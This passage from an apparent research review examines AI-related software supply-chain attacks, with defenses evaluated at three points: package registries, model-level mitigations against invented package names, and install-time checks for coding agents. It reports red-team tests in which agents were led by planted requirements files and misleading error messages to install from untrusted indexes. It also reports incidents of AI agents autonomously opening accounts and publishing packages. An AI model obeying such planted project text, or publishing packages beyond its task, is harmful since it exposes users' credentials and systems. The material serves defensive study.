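A real increase could have other causes. The May worm's source code became public on May 12, and Unit 42 reports that copycats were soon using it. Stolen publishing tokens also make the next attack easier. When Wiz checked the npm tokens stolen in the Nx attack, over 40% still worked.

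ESET's figures for skills have similar problems. Palmer (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* that the number of malicious skills ESET blocked rose from about 600 to over 3,000 during ESET's reporting period, March to May 2026. ESET says the total number of skills was also growing quickly, but without the total at the start, it's impossible to tell whether the malicious share rose. Palmer introduces the figures as evidence that criminals increasingly use agents to plan and carry out attacks, but many of these skills are traps for other people's agents, and a person can write one without using AI.

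There is even less evidence that AI makes these attacks more successful. AI added little to the Nx theft, and more than nine in ten of the prt-scan attempts failed. The most damaging attacks in Amazon's report began with someone deceiving a maintainer, and Amazon doesn't attribute the deception to AI. Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) similarly concludes that AI-enabled threats became more visible but mostly added to methods attackers already used. AI may well be saving these attackers time. Researchers would need to compare similar attacks with and without AI to find out whether it also gets them more victims, and none of these reports does so.

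## Evaluations of registry defenses

To attack through a registry, an attacker needs a package name that the registry will accept, an account to publish from, and enough time before removal for somebody to install the package. Registries have defenses at each point, which apply to people, scripts and agents alike. They often report how many people use a defense and how quickly they remove malware, but rarely how many attacks a defense has stopped. Most measurements of attacks stopped come from researchers who run detectors on collections of past attacks.

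### Rules about names

The simplest rule is normalization. Before comparing names, PyPI converts capitals to lowercase and treats hyphens, underscores and full stops as the same character, so nobody can register `Plot_Well` once `plot-well` exists. This barely burdens honest publishers. Of the 1,232 attacks that Neupane and colleagues collected, 722 came from one RubyGems campaign. A stricter rule that ignored separators altogether would probably have blocked most of that campaign.

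Registries can also keep lists of prohibited names, though these can only include names that somebody has already thought of. When npm removes malware, it often puts its own placeholder under the name, as it did with 13 names that Churilov's models still suggested.

Similarity rules go further and usually rely on edit distance, the smallest number of single characters that must be added, removed or replaced to turn one name into another. A rule against names within two edits of a popular package would stop `plotwel`, which is one edit from `plotwell`, but accept `plotwell-slides`, which is seven edits away and is the kind of name a model invents.

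Widening the edit-distance limit doesn't solve this. Churilov compared the 104 names that all five models had invented with every registered package and found that 81 were within two edits of one. Some of these matches are coincidental, because millions of names are registered. A registry that rejected every new name this close to an existing one would turn away many honest publishers. Comparing new names only with popular packages would turn away fewer, but it would miss invented names that resemble only obscure packages.

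PyPI (2025) reports that it now automatically flags possible typosquatting when somebody creates a project, but doesn't say how many flags it has raised or how many were correct. Churilov's disclosure provides the best evidence on how PyPI's rules handle invented names. According to PyPI's security team, outsiders could still register 41 of the disclosed names despite normalization and the list of prohibited names. Churilov first counted 109 PyPI names in the disclosure and later 121, so the rules blocked 62% to 66% of them.

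The share could be higher or lower for names that models invented, because at least 29 names on the list were correct import names or existing packages, and PyPI did not say which 41 were open. An attacker also needs only one open name, preferably a common one.

The security company Socket judged that 12 of the 18 disclosed names were available for outsiders to register on npm. Of the other six, one was taken by a real package, one was taken by an npm placeholder, and four began with `@ember/`, a scope (owner's prefix) under which only the Ember organization can publish.

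A scope reserves every name under it for its owner, including names that nobody has used yet. It doesn't protect unscoped names made from the same words. In 208 of the attacks that Neupane and colleagues collected, the attacker turned an owner's scope prefix into part of an unscoped name.

### Reserved prefixes on PyPI

PyPI has no scopes, but *PEP 752* (Lev, 2024) proposes letting organizations reserve a name prefix for their own future uploads. If the company Acme reserved `acme-`, an outsider could no longer register `acme-ledger` on PyPI and wait for Acme's systems to install it. The reservation would also stop outsiders from registering invented names that start with `acme-`, but not invented names without a reserved prefix.

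*PEP 752*, a proposal to allow package name prefixes to be reserved on PyPI, was still a draft in June 2026. In the proposal's discussion thread on Python's forum, Lev argues that PyPI's existing automatic protection against typosquatting is insufficient. Few participants seem to dispute that attacks happen, and their objections are mostly about fairness and work. One opposes placing corporations in a tier above volunteers and would prefer a namespace for every user. Another, giving feedback from the software company Sentry, asks what happens if the wrong person reserves a prefix or if its owner stops responding.

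Someone at PyPI would have to settle disputes over prefixes. PyPI handled more than 500 requests about project name ownership in 2025 and had only recently cleared a nine-month backlog. Prefix disputes would probably be harder, because each one could affect many packages.

### Projects on more than one index

Stufft's *PEP 708* addresses dependency confusion without reserving package names. Under the proposal, pip would stop with an error if it found `acme-ledger` on both Acme's index and PyPI, unless it had evidence that both indexes carried the same project.

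Stufft allows two kinds of evidence that projects on different indexes are the same. The operator of an index can declare that its copy "tracks" a project on another index, which suits mirrors and indexes that only supply extra builds. A project's owner can also list all the places where the project is available, but pip should accept the list only if every index gives the same one. Under these rules, the attacker who registered `torchtriton` on PyPI could not have changed PyTorch's own index to match, so the installation would have failed without installing the attacker's package.

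An outsider could still register a private package's name on PyPI and break its owner's installations until the owner got the name removed or users told pip which index to use. Stufft therefore wants installers to let users choose the index for a package, and suggests that some projects register their names on other indexes in advance. A broken installation is far better than stolen keys, but an agent might try to work around the error. The agents in Matter's experiments often wrote a substitute when they could not obtain a package.

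The proposal also trusts whoever runs an index, because the user chose that index. An attacker who got a hostile index into a project's settings could declare that the index's packages track the ones on PyPI, and the check would pass. The proposal therefore defends against ambiguous sources, but not against the wrong sources that Bagmar and Saraf's agents often accepted.

As of February 2026, three years after Stufft wrote the proposal, Python's developers had accepted it only provisionally. It becomes final once PyPI, at least one other index and pip have all implemented it, with pip's version initially off by default. Paul Moore, who made the decision, explained in the discussion that the proposal only specifies how indexes publish the information. It does not require installers to use that information, so its security benefit depends on what pip eventually does.

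### Detectors for confusing names

A registry can also let a suspicious name through and use a program to examine the package more closely. *ConfuGuard* (Jiang, Çakar and colleagues, 2025) describes the detector that one firm used to find the 630 attacks mentioned earlier. The detector compares less popular packages with popular ones (on PyPI, npm and RubyGems, those with at least 5,000 downloads a week). Besides edit distance, it uses a language tool trained on about 9.1 million package names to recognize names with related meanings.

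ConfuGuard then tries to rule out legitimate packages by checking, for example, whether a package has a distinct purpose, a proper description, or the same maintainer as the package it resembles. AgentGuard, from Li and colleagues, also compares the contents of the two packages, including their size, files, dependencies and code.

For each test, the table gives precision (the share of flagged packages that were attacks), recall (the share of attacks that the detector flagged), and the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless packages that it flagged). The first test set consists of known attacks and harmless packages with similar names. The second consists of cases that security analysts reviewed while developing and using ConfuGuard. The top two rows are calculated from counts that Jiang and colleagues published.

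| Detector and tester | Test set | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConfuGuard, tested by its developers | Known attacks | 87% | 80% | 16% |
| ConfuGuard, tested by its developers | Analysts' cases | 22% | 84% | 52% |
| ConfuGuard, tested by AgentGuard's developers | Known attacks | 79% | 82% | 38% |
| ConfuGuard, tested by AgentGuard's developers | Analysts' cases | 55% | 53% | 49% |
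| AgentGuard, tested by its developers | Known attacks | 98% | 92% | 5% |
| AgentGuard, tested by its developers | Analysts' cases | 63% | 64% | 14% |

Jiang and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 13%, but they divided 72 false alarms by 543 packages, and the test had only 463 harmless ones. Li and colleagues cite a rate of 28% from a later version of the ConfuGuard paper. Their own precision figures for ConfuGuard are inconsistent with the recall and false-alarm rates they report. With those rates, precision would be about 87% on known attacks and 29% on the analysts' cases.

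In its developers' tests, AgentGuard beat ConfuGuard on every measure. ConfuGuard's developers, however, measured 84% recall for ConfuGuard on the analysts' cases, well above AgentGuard's 64%, but with far more false alarms. The analysts' cases are also unfair to ConfuGuard because they came from its own alerts, so the harmless ones are mostly packages it had already flagged by mistake. AgentGuard's developers also trained their detector on other packages from the same two collections and chose the best alarm threshold for each collection. Both choices tend to make a detector look better than it would on new uploads.

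The word "attack" here also covers packages that contain no malware. Of the first 301 threats that the firm's analysts confirmed with ConfuGuard, only 63 contained malware. The analysts classed 230 as stealthy, meaning that the package looked like an imitation and might become harmful later. This concern is reasonable, because in 32 of 240 earlier npm attacks (13%) the attackers added the malware at least five days after publishing the package. But a registry that removes packages because they might become harmful will sometimes remove ones that never would have, and nobody can check most of these judgments.

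Even a low false-alarm rate creates a lot of work when real attacks are rare. If AgentGuard wrongly flagged 5% of the roughly 210,000 confusingly named npm packages that Neupane and colleagues found, reviewers would have to clear more than 10,000 harmless packages.

Attackers can also adapt. Li and colleagues simulated an attacker who faked details such as a license and a valid link to source code. AgentGuard's recall fell from 92% to 85% on known attacks and from 64% to 43% on the analysts' cases. A version that ignored those details caught 61% of the analysts' cases with or without the forgery, so it did better than the full version when the details were faked. Some of AgentGuard's other signals, such as a package's age and the time since its last release, are of little use on the day the package is created.

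Neither team measured how well its detector handles package names that models invent. Both detectors check whether a new package imitates a popular one, so they should usually miss an invented name that doesn't resemble a popular package's name.

False alarms also harm publishers whose packages are wrongly flagged. Jiang and colleagues describe a customer of the firm whose package had no README and a name similar to another package's. ConfuGuard flagged it as a possible stealthy attack, and the customer felt that this had damaged its reputation. The firm responded by adding its customers to a list of trusted publishers. A volunteer would have had no such relationship with the firm.

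### Limits on new accounts

In 2025 a spam campaign created more than 250 PyPI accounts and published over 1,500 projects. PyPI removed the projects, disabled the accounts and stopped accepting addresses from the email provider inbox.ru. The campaign averaged about six projects per account, so a modest per-account limit would hardly have slowed it.

Blocking a whole email provider is quick, but it shuts out honest users, and a spammer can move to another provider. PyPI had at one point also barred addresses from Outlook and Hotmail, which many ordinary people use. By December 2026 it was accepting them again and had a more selective check, which looks at the reputation of each address and rejects disposable ones. PyPI has not reported how many malicious accounts the check has prevented or how many honest users it has turned away.

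The Mythos 5 incident is a rough test of how sign-up obstacles affect an agent. The model needed more than 1,000 actions to open an email account and a PyPI account, but it succeeded. A difficult sign-up form can slow an agent down, and it can also make impatient new human users give up.

The main risk to existing accounts is takeover. PyPI requires two-factor authentication, but a fake login page can steal a typed code along with the password. Hardware keys and passkeys resist this because they work only on the genuine site. PyPI reports that more than 52% of active users had such a method by the end of 2025, and it now asks the rest to confirm some logins by email. It also watches for expired domains, since an attacker who buys a maintainer's old domain can receive their password-reset messages.

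These measures protect maintainers from impostors but don't stop an attacker who opens a new account and secures it properly. They also create support work for registries, because people lose their keys and phones. PyPI resolved 2,221 account recovery requests in 2025, compared with about 2,000 malware reports, though it doesn't say how many of the requests involved a lost second factor.

### Trusted publishing

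Many projects release packages through an automated build service, which traditionally needed a stored token. Anyone who copied the token could publish as the project. In 2025 attackers altered the build instructions of a wide range of GitHub projects so that the builds sent such tokens to the attackers' servers. PyPI cancelled the stolen tokens and found no sign that anyone had used them on PyPI.

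With trusted publishing, the maintainer tells the registry which repository and build process may release the package. At each release, the build service proves its identity and gets a credential that soon expires, so there is no long-lived token to steal. PyPI counted more than 50,000 projects using it by the end of 2025, roughly 6% of the names on the registry. These projects produced over 20% of the year's uploads, so more active projects seem to have adopted it first.

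Adoption figures don't show how many attacks trusted publishing has prevented. The case for it is based mainly on how attackers have gained access to packages. In March 2026, attackers put malware into LiteLLM and telnyx. PyPI's incident report (PyPI, 2026) notes that most malware on PyPI comes in new packages, but these two were already established, so checks on new names would not have caught the malicious releases. Both projects have since adopted trusted publishing.

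Switching to trusted publishing helps only if the project also cancels its old tokens. The attacker published the unauthorized Cline release with a token that Cline believed it had already cancelled. Trusted publishing also requires a supported build service, which is an extra burden for maintainers of small packages who normally release from a laptop. It also shifts the target from the token to the build process, which the attacker abused in the Ultralytics case.

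The registry must also identify the build process correctly. Bloom Security found that npm recognized a trusted GitHub repository by its name rather than its permanent ID, so somebody who obtained a name that a project had given up might inherit the project's right to publish. Adebayo (2026), in *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks*, reports that more than 1,500 packages were vulnerable, with over 10 million combined downloads. GitHub fixed the flaw on October 2, 2026, almost four months after Bloom reported it.

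Bloom also says it stopped a customer's AI agent from installing one of the vulnerable packages. The package was open to takeover but may not have been taken over, so the agent was not necessarily about to install malware. The flaw is still serious because the affected maintainers had followed security advice and could not have seen the mistake from their side.

PyPI no longer accepts new files for a release more than 14 days old. The rule prevents an attacker who gains the ability to publish from adding a harmful file to an old version that projects already trust. It is a precaution with no record of attacks stopped, because PyPI knows of no attack that used this method. Maintainers who want to add a build for a new platform months later now have to make a new release.

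### What provenance can prove

Trusted publishing also makes provenance easier to produce. According to Sigstore, the project that supplies the signing system, a project that uses trusted publishing with the standard GitHub publishing tool creates a signed record for each file by default. On PyPI, 17% of uploads in 2025 included such a record.

A provenance record shows which repository and build process produced a file. If a package's releases normally have provenance, a release without it may have been built elsewhere and published with a stolen token, as in the Cline case. Missing provenance means little if the package has never had it.

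The provenance record does not show whether the code is safe. If an attacker gets harmful code into the repository or takes control of the build process, the build service will still sign an accurate record of where it built the malware. On August 28, 2026, Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* described a compromised release of an npm code generator that had valid provenance. The malware ran on installation, collected cloud credentials, and could republish itself on npm, RubyGems and PyPI.

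An agent that treated valid provenance as a sign of safety would have accepted this release. An agent would do better to use the record to check that the release came from the expected place, and to judge the code separately. Provenance also does not help detect a slopsquatter, who can set up a repository, build the package there and get a valid record for it.

### Scanning and removal

Nobody has to approve a package before it is published, so scanners and outside researchers find most malware after it is available. Scanners have trouble telling malicious packages from honest ones because both often do the same things. A backup tool and a credential thief, for example, may both read files and send them to a server. *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, by Guo, Liu and colleagues, reports false-positive rates of 15% to 30% for existing detectors of malicious PyPI packages and proposes a replacement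 for them.

PyPI gained more than 130,000 new projects in 2025. A scanner with a 15% false positive rate would have wrongly flagged about 19,500 of them, or more than 50 a day, without counting new releases of older projects. Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues argue in *One Detector Fits All* that a registry needs a much lower false positive rate than a company that checks only the packages it uses. They also criticize current detectors for not accounting for attackers who rewrite their code to avoid detection, a task that is now easy to delegate to an agent.

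PyPI therefore relies on people to confirm reports. It dealt with 66% of the malware reports it received in 2025 within four hours and 92% within a day. The slowest took four days. PyPI received more than 2,800 reports in the year before Python's main US conference in May 2026.

These times start when somebody reports a package, not when the attacker uploads it. If nobody notices malware for a month and PyPI removes it two hours after a report, it counts as a two-hour case. The figures also leave out malware that nobody has reported. The total time from upload to removal can be very short for packages that attract attention. For example, PyPI took less than an hour to remove the package that Mythos 5 published.

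An attacker who takes over a popular package can still reach many machines within a few hours. The compromised LiteLLM releases had about 119,000 downloads before PyPI quarantined the project, which blocks installation while administrators investigate. The count includes mirrors and scanners, but many of the downloads must have been real installations. A newly registered package with an invented name may get only a handful of installations a day, so removing it within hours eliminates most of its value to an attacker. Fast removal also makes cooldowns more useful, because the malware is often gone before the delay ends.

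### Review when agents can publish in bulk

According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, Mike Fiedler is PyPI's only full-time safety employee and works with a handful of volunteer administrators and outside reporters. Fiedler told a packaging meeting in 2026 that people create between 8,000 and 24,000 new projects a month.

OpenAI's agents submitted more than 2,000 packages to RubyGems in two days. PyPI received about that many malware reports in all of 2025, although one report can cover several packages. Scripts have produced far more packages. SC Media's *Open source malware surges in 2025* cites Sonatype's count of more than 454,600 new malicious packages across the main registries in 2025, and mentions one account that published over 150,000 in days. If the total includes all of that account's packages, they make up about a third of it.

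A flood from one account is fairly easy to clean up, because administrators can remove everything the account published. PyPI could also deal with the 1,500 spam projects together once it had recognized the campaign. An agent that opened many accounts and gave each package different code, a different purpose and a convincing README would be harder to stop, because administrators might have to decide on each package separately. Nobody has published a test of how registry reviewers handle such packages. The RubyGems packages were easier to handle than they could have been, since many had random-looking names and hundreds contained "oai".

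OpenSSF's advice for registries mostly predates this problem. *Principles for Package Repository Security* recommends that every registry act against typosquatting, and that more advanced ones let people report suspicious packages through a website, a command or another program. Automated reporting helps researchers submit findings, but it can also lengthen the queue. If agents readily write reports as well as packages, volunteers will have to check both.

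Registries suspend sign-ups when they receive more malicious uploads than they can handle. PyPI once suspended new accounts for about 30 hours over a weekend because its administrators could not keep up, according to Veracode's *PyPI New Account Suspension Pauses Attacks*. In March 2024, it suspended both new accounts and new projects for almost 11 hours during a malware campaign, according to Python Infrastructure's *PyPI New User Registration and New Project Creation Temporarily Suspended* (2024). RubyGems kept sign-ups closed for four days in May 2026.

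A suspension stops attackers who need new accounts, along with every honest newcomer. Attackers with working accounts can continue unless the registry also blocks new projects. The effect may last only as long as the suspension. Veracode credits the 30-hour pause with stopping one attack "for the moment", and OpenAI's agents submitted another 83 packages to RubyGems in June, about a month after it reopened.

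## Evaluations of safeguards inside the model

Registries can act only once somebody tries to publish a package. Another approach is to stop the model from writing invented names. Researchers have tried giving the model extra information, restricting what it can write, and retraining it. Several of these methods remove most invented names, and one removes all of them under certain conditions. But most of the methods use a list of registered packages to decide which names are real, so they can fail once an attacker registers an invented name.

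### Retrieval, self-checking and fine-tuning

Spracklen and colleagues also tested three ways to make models invent fewer package names in their 2024 study. They tried these on two small open models: DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, which had done well in their main experiment, and CodeLlama 7B, which had done badly.

Retrieval gives a model relevant facts before it answers. The team had another model write questions that each of the 20,000 most popular PyPI packages could help with, which produced 65,000 short statements about what packages are for. For every programming question, a search found the five closest statements and added them to the prompt. The model could still name other packages.

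With self-checking, the researchers asked the model whether the packages it had just named were valid. If it labeled one invalid, they had it answer again without that package, up to five times. This works only if a model can recognize package names it has made up. DeepSeek was fairly good at this, but CodeLlama tended to label packages valid whether or not they existed.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on selected examples. The team took the answers from its main experiment, removed those with invented packages, and trained the models on the remaining 560,000. The table shows the share of named packages that were invented.

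| Method | DeepSeek | CodeLlama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 26.3% |
| Retrieval | 12.2% | 13.4% |
| Self-checking | 13.0% | 25.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.7% | 10.3% |
| All three | 2.4% | 9.3% |

Fine-tuning reduced invented package names the most, but it made the models worse at programming. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems with automatic tests, the share of problems DeepSeek solved at the first attempt fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, and CodeLlama's share fell from 19.6% to 16.4%. DeepSeek's result contradicts the claim in Spracklen and colleagues' abstract that their methods reduced invented names "while maintaining code quality".

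Retrieval helped less in Rust. Zheng and colleagues tried retrieval and self-checking on three open models that invented about 20% of their packages. Self-checking lowered the rate by two to three percentage points. Retrieval lowered it by one to two points for two of the models and slightly raised it for the third, even though the prompt also listed the parts of Rust's standard library that models most often mistook for packages.

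### Restricting the model to listed names

A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens, giving every possible next token a probability before it writes each one. PackMonitor (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a program that changes these probabilities while the model is writing. It acts only after the model writes `pip install` inside a block of code, and then rules out any token that could not lead to a name on a list of 706,618 PyPI packages.

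Suppose the list contains `plotwell` and `plotwell-charts`, but no other name that begins with `plotwell`. Once the model has written `plotwell-`, it can continue with "charts" but not with "slides". It also can't end the name partway through, because PackMonitor lets a name end only when it matches an entry on the list.

Liu and colleagues tested five open models with 1,000 rounds of automatically generated questions each. PackMonitor reduced the share of recommended packages that were invented from between 3.3% and 8.4% to zero. Answers took 7% to 28% longer on average. They put the added time at 0.05 to 0.3 seconds per answer, but their results show almost 0.6 seconds for CodeLlama. Converting the list into a searchable form takes about four seconds, but PackMonitor can save the result and reuse it.

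All five models got the same HumanEval scores with and without PackMonitor, as expected, because PackMonitor stays inactive while a model writes ordinary code. For comparison, Liu and colleagues cite losses of about 27 points for the fine-tuned DeepSeek and 14 for the fine-tuned CodeLlama. They attribute both figures to the 2024 study, but that study's CodeLlama scores, quoted above, differ by only about three points.

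PackMonitor's guarantee of zero invented names covers only names that follow `pip install` in a chat answer. It does not cover import statements, requirements files or build settings, and the evaluation did not include coding agents. An agent could add an invented name such as `plotwell-slides` to `requirements.txt` and then tell pip to install everything in the file. PackMonitor would miss the name because it never appeared after `pip install`.

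The guarantee also doesn't cover whether a package is the right one. A model that starts writing an invented name has to finish it as one of the 700,000 listed names, which could easily belong to an unrelated package or a typosquat. Liu and colleagues checked whether the recommended packages existed, not whether they suited the task. CodeLlama recommended 1,514 packages with PackMonitor and 1,004 without it, so the restriction may have changed more than the invented names.

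PackMonitor requires control over the model's token probabilities. People who run open models and companies that run commercial ones have that control, but users of commercial models generally can't add PackMonitor themselves.

### Retraining with less damage

Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, return to retraining and try to avoid the damage that fine-tuning did in 2024. Their method, adaptive unlearning, starts with 20 programming questions that lead a model to name both real and invented packages. A program then looks up each name in a copy of PyPI's package list.

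The training then makes the real package names more likely and the invented ones less likely, while keeping all other text close to what the model would have written without this training. An early version left the other text out of the training, and the model's programming got much worse.

The model trains on the same batch of answers several times before it writes new ones. With one pass per batch, 13.8% of packages were invented, compared with 4.0% after 14 passes. When a question stops producing invented names, or after five rounds of new answers, the model rewords it and training continues with the new wording. This is meant to keep the model from memorizing how to answer 20 particular questions.

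The method reduced the rate of invented packages from 21.2% to 2.6% for a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and from 27.8% to 6.1% for one with 16 billion. The smaller model's average score on four programming tests rose from 67.0% to 68.6%, while the larger model's fell from 77.4% to 73.2%. A simpler method, which only trained the models to avoid invented names, left both average scores almost unchanged but reduced the rate of invented packages less, to 7.2% for the smaller model and 13.8% for the larger one.

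The test was small and fairly easy. Its 40 questions were two rewordings of each of the 20 training questions, so the results show that the training still works when the questions are rephrased, but not how well it works on other tasks.

The side effects may also be larger than they first appear. Spracklen and colleagues emphasize that the smaller model's answers about packages changed about 18 times as much as its code, using a standard measure of how much its probabilities changed. But by the same measure, its responses to general instructions changed about 70% as much as its answers about packages.

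*Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes BOUND, a method that finds the five parts of a model that most affect its choice between real and invented package names, then trains a small add-on for those parts with 50 questions. The researchers tested three open models on several hundred other questions. This test was harder because they used only questions for which the model had often invented packages.

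BOUND cut the average share of invented package names from 44% to 15% in response to requests for a list of packages and from 33% to 22% for install commands, but only from 26% to 23% for code. Ordinary programming help most resembles the requests for code, where BOUND had the least effect. BOUND did little damage to coding ability, as first-attempt scores on the HumanEval coding benchmark changed by less than 1.5 points.

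A low rate of invented package names can be misleading. Two of the fully fine-tuned models in the comparison wrote none in the install-command test because they had almost completely stopped naming packages.

### Seven defenses without retraining

In August 2026 Djire and colleagues compared seven defenses that don't change a model's training. They asked eight open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to list useful packages for 1,000 tasks in each of four programming languages.

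Besides retrieval and self-checking, the team tested five rules for choosing the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, whereas models normally pick at random among the likely ones. Contrastive decoding favors tokens that a stronger model rates higher than a weaker one does. DoLa similarly compares early and late layers of a single model, and ALCD does this only for some tokens. Nudging uses a second model when the first gives no token a high probability.

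The table gives the average share of invented packages across all 32 combinations of model and language, calculated from the published results. The last column covers requests that told the model to install and use a package that did not exist.

| Defense | Ordinary requests | Requests naming a nonexistent package |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.7% | 73.2% |
| Retrieval | 18.1% | 59.3% |
| Self-checking | 25.6% | 59.9% |
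| Greedy decoding | 25.6% | 74.7% |
| Nudging | 26.5% | 73.8% |
| Contrastive decoding | 29.8% | 74.8% |
| ALCD | 33.8% | 81.1% |
| DoLa | 38.0% | 84.9% |

Retrieval did best overall, with the lowest rate of invented packages in 19 of the 32 model-language combinations. But in JavaScript it made seven of the eight models worse and raised the average rate from 23% to 36%. Djire and colleagues suspect a problem with the collection of npm packages they searched or with the search settings. The best defense also varied by model. Self-checking worked best for Llama in all four languages. DoLa made one DeepSeek model invent more than 80% of its packages in every language.

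Greedy decoding needs no extra model or database, and it scored highest for usefulness, which the team measured partly by whether the recommended packages resembled the one each task was based on. But the usefulness scores don't appear to include retrieval, so they may leave out greedy decoding's strongest competitor. For two of the eight models, the results for greedy decoding also match those with no defense to the decimal in all four languages, which is very unlikely if the models pick tokens at random when there is no defense. Without those two models, greedy decoding lowers the average from 30.7% to 25.3%.

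Safeguards that worked when models listed packages did not always work when models wrote whole programs. The whole-program test did not include retrieval. In that test, self-checking led models to use more real packages but also more invented ones. Nudging sometimes broke the code, and one DeepSeek model made syntax errors in 29% of its Rust programs when nudged.

When the request contained a nonexistent package, none of the five token rules lowered the average. The rules adjust probabilities without checking whether a package exists, and a model is much more likely to produce a name that appears in the prompt. Retrieval and self-checking helped, but most of the packages were still invented. A coding agent that reads a wrong name in a README faces a similar problem, though the agents in Bagmar and Saraf's tests used far more capable models. No study of these safeguards tested the large commercial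 models that most coding agents use.

### When the registry decides which names are real

Suppose a model often recommends a package called `plotwell-slides`, which nobody has published, and an attacker then registers the name on PyPI. The table shows how each method would treat the name before and after the registration.

| Method | Before registration | After registration |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on filtered answers | The filter removes answers that contain the name. | The answers stay in, and the model learns to repeat the name. |
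| Adaptive unlearning | Training makes the name less likely. | Training makes the name more likely. |
| PackMonitor | The model can't write the name in an install command. | The model can write it once somebody updates the list. |
| BOUND | Training makes the name less likely. | Nothing changes if the attacker published after the model's knowledge cutoff. |
| Retrieval from popular packages | The search doesn't suggest the name. | The search suggests it only if the package becomes popular. |
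| Self-checking from memory | The model may or may not reject the name. | Nothing changes until the model learns about the package. |

Spracklen and colleagues saw this problem in 2024, when they rejected simply filtering a model's answers through a list of registered packages. The problem is worse with adaptive unlearning, because the training would teach the model to recommend the attacker's package. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that nothing in the process would reveal the mistake. They advise training only with a copy of the registry audited for such packages, but an auditor would have trouble recognizing one that the attacker had left harmless for now.

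BOUND avoids part of the problem by counting a package as real only if it had a release before the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends. An attacker who registers `plotwell-slides` after that date gains nothing from the training. The rule also treats every legitimate package first published since then as invented, and it does not help with names that attackers registered earlier. A company could similarly give PackMonitor a short list of approved packages. That would keep out most attackers' packages, but someone would have to review every addition.

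The same weakness affects how researchers measure success. Suppose a model names 100 packages and five of those mentions are `plotwell-slides`. Its rate of invented names is 5% the day before the attacker registers that name and 0% the day after, even though the model has not changed and its advice is now dangerous.

Outsiders had registered very few of the names in Churilov's test, so most of the names these methods block would do no immediate harm. The security benefit is mostly indirect. Fewer invented names end up in READMEs and skills, where they can remain available for an attacker to register, as `react-codeshift` did, and attackers have fewer names to collect.

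PackMonitor provides less of this indirect protection than retraining does, because it doesn't change which package names the underlying model tends to generate. An attacker could run the same open model without PackMonitor, find unregistered names that it generates, and register one. After the next update to PackMonitor's list, the protected model could output that name.

### Attacks that involve no invented name

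A model that never invented a package name could still install malware. An agent might correctly request `acme-ledger`, the private package from the earlier example of dependency confusion, and pip could fetch an outsider's copy from PyPI. None of the methods in these studies checks which index a package will come from. They also can't detect a compromised release, such as the malicious versions of LiteLLM, because the package's name is real. Catching these attacks requires checking the index and the release, which usually has to happen just before installation.

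A public list can block the name of a private package. If Acme used PackMonitor with only PyPI's names, the model could not write `acme-ledger` in an install command until Acme added the name to the list or an attacker registered it on PyPI.

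## Evaluations of safeguards at install time

After an agent chooses a package, it still has to run an install command, so a safeguard can intervene before the package's code runs. Safeguards range in strength from instructions the agent can ignore to limits it can't easily get around. Researchers have tested some of the weaker ones with agents, but the case for the stronger ones rests mostly on general security practice and replays of past attacks.

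### Security prompts

The simplest safeguard is a sentence or two in the agent's instructions. Bagmar and Saraf tried three such prompts on the project with an untrusted index hidden in its requirements file. The first told the agent only to be careful about security, the second to verify package names and sources, and the third to flag any index other than PyPI. For each prompt, they ran three OpenAI models in Codex five times each. Without any of these prompts, the agents never caught the index. Detection rose to 33% with the first prompt, 87% with the second and 93% with the third.

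The improvement is real but probably smaller than it looks, because the third prompt names the exact option the attack used, and the same models had caught this attack in 9 of 30 runs of the main test without any of these prompts. A prompt that treats every other index as dangerous will also cause needless warnings, since PyTorch's own index appears in more than 10,000 requirements files by Bagmar and Saraf's rough count. They don't report a false-alarm rate for the prompts.

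The same prompts had no effect on a project that specified a vulnerable version of a package. The agents installed it in every run, though one remarked that the version was quite old. When Bagmar and Saraf then told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check every version against known flaws, it refused to install the package in 10 of 10 runs, compared with 2 of 10 without the instruction. The model could evidently identify the flaw but rarely checked for it unless told to. Anyone who relies on prompts therefore has to anticipate each kind of attack.

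In another test, Sonnet installed a malicious package from an untrusted index in all ten runs. When the user then casually asked for a security review of what it had installed, it found the problem every time. The package's code could already have run by then, so the review would mainly help the user identify which passwords and keys to replace.

### An automatic check before installation

Bagmar and Saraf also wrote a program of about 400 lines that examines each pip install command in Claude Code before it runs. It blocks the command if any of seven checks finds a problem:

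- The name is very close to that of a popular package.
- PyPI has no package with that name.
- The package first appeared less than 30 days ago.
- The command uses an unfamiliar index.
- The requirements file adds an unfamiliar index.
- The command points pip to a different settings file.
- The version has a known flaw that a later release fixes.

The program caught 10 of the 11 scenarios tested, including the vulnerable version that every agent had installed. It missed the error message that recommended an unrelated package, because that package exists on PyPI and its name looks normal. The agents had refused that package every time, so the program and the agents each caught a case that the other missed.

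Bagmar and Saraf designed the checks for these scenarios, and they acknowledge that the result doesn't show how well the program would handle new ones. The program also misses installs that don't name a package on the command line, such as `uv sync`, which installs the packages listed in the project's settings. One of the ten catches is puzzling because the README in the build-file scenario told agents to run `make setup`, and the published outline of the program lets through any command that isn't a pip install. Bagmar and Saraf say that a finished version should examine the full set of packages about to be installed instead of the text of the command.

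In a test on the 1,000 most-downloaded PyPI packages, the name and source checks wrongly flagged five, including `tomli`, which is one letter away from `toml`. The real false-alarm rate is probably higher than 0.5%, because the test left out the age and version checks and did not cover projects that need a second index. Less popular packages are also more likely to have a name that resembles a popular one. A company's private packages would fail the existence check unless the company made an exception for them.

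### Invented names that already exist

A check that a package exists will miss any invented name that an attacker has registered. Raj and Sahu's detector flagged 179 package references, 90 of which were to packages already on PyPI.

This finding shows that many wrong or doubtful names would pass an existence check, but not that half of all invented names are traps. A single name, `pil`, accounts for 36 of the 90. It is the import name of the image library Pillow, so the model probably confused the library's two names. Raj and Sahu did not inspect every package and say some may be small legitimate projects.

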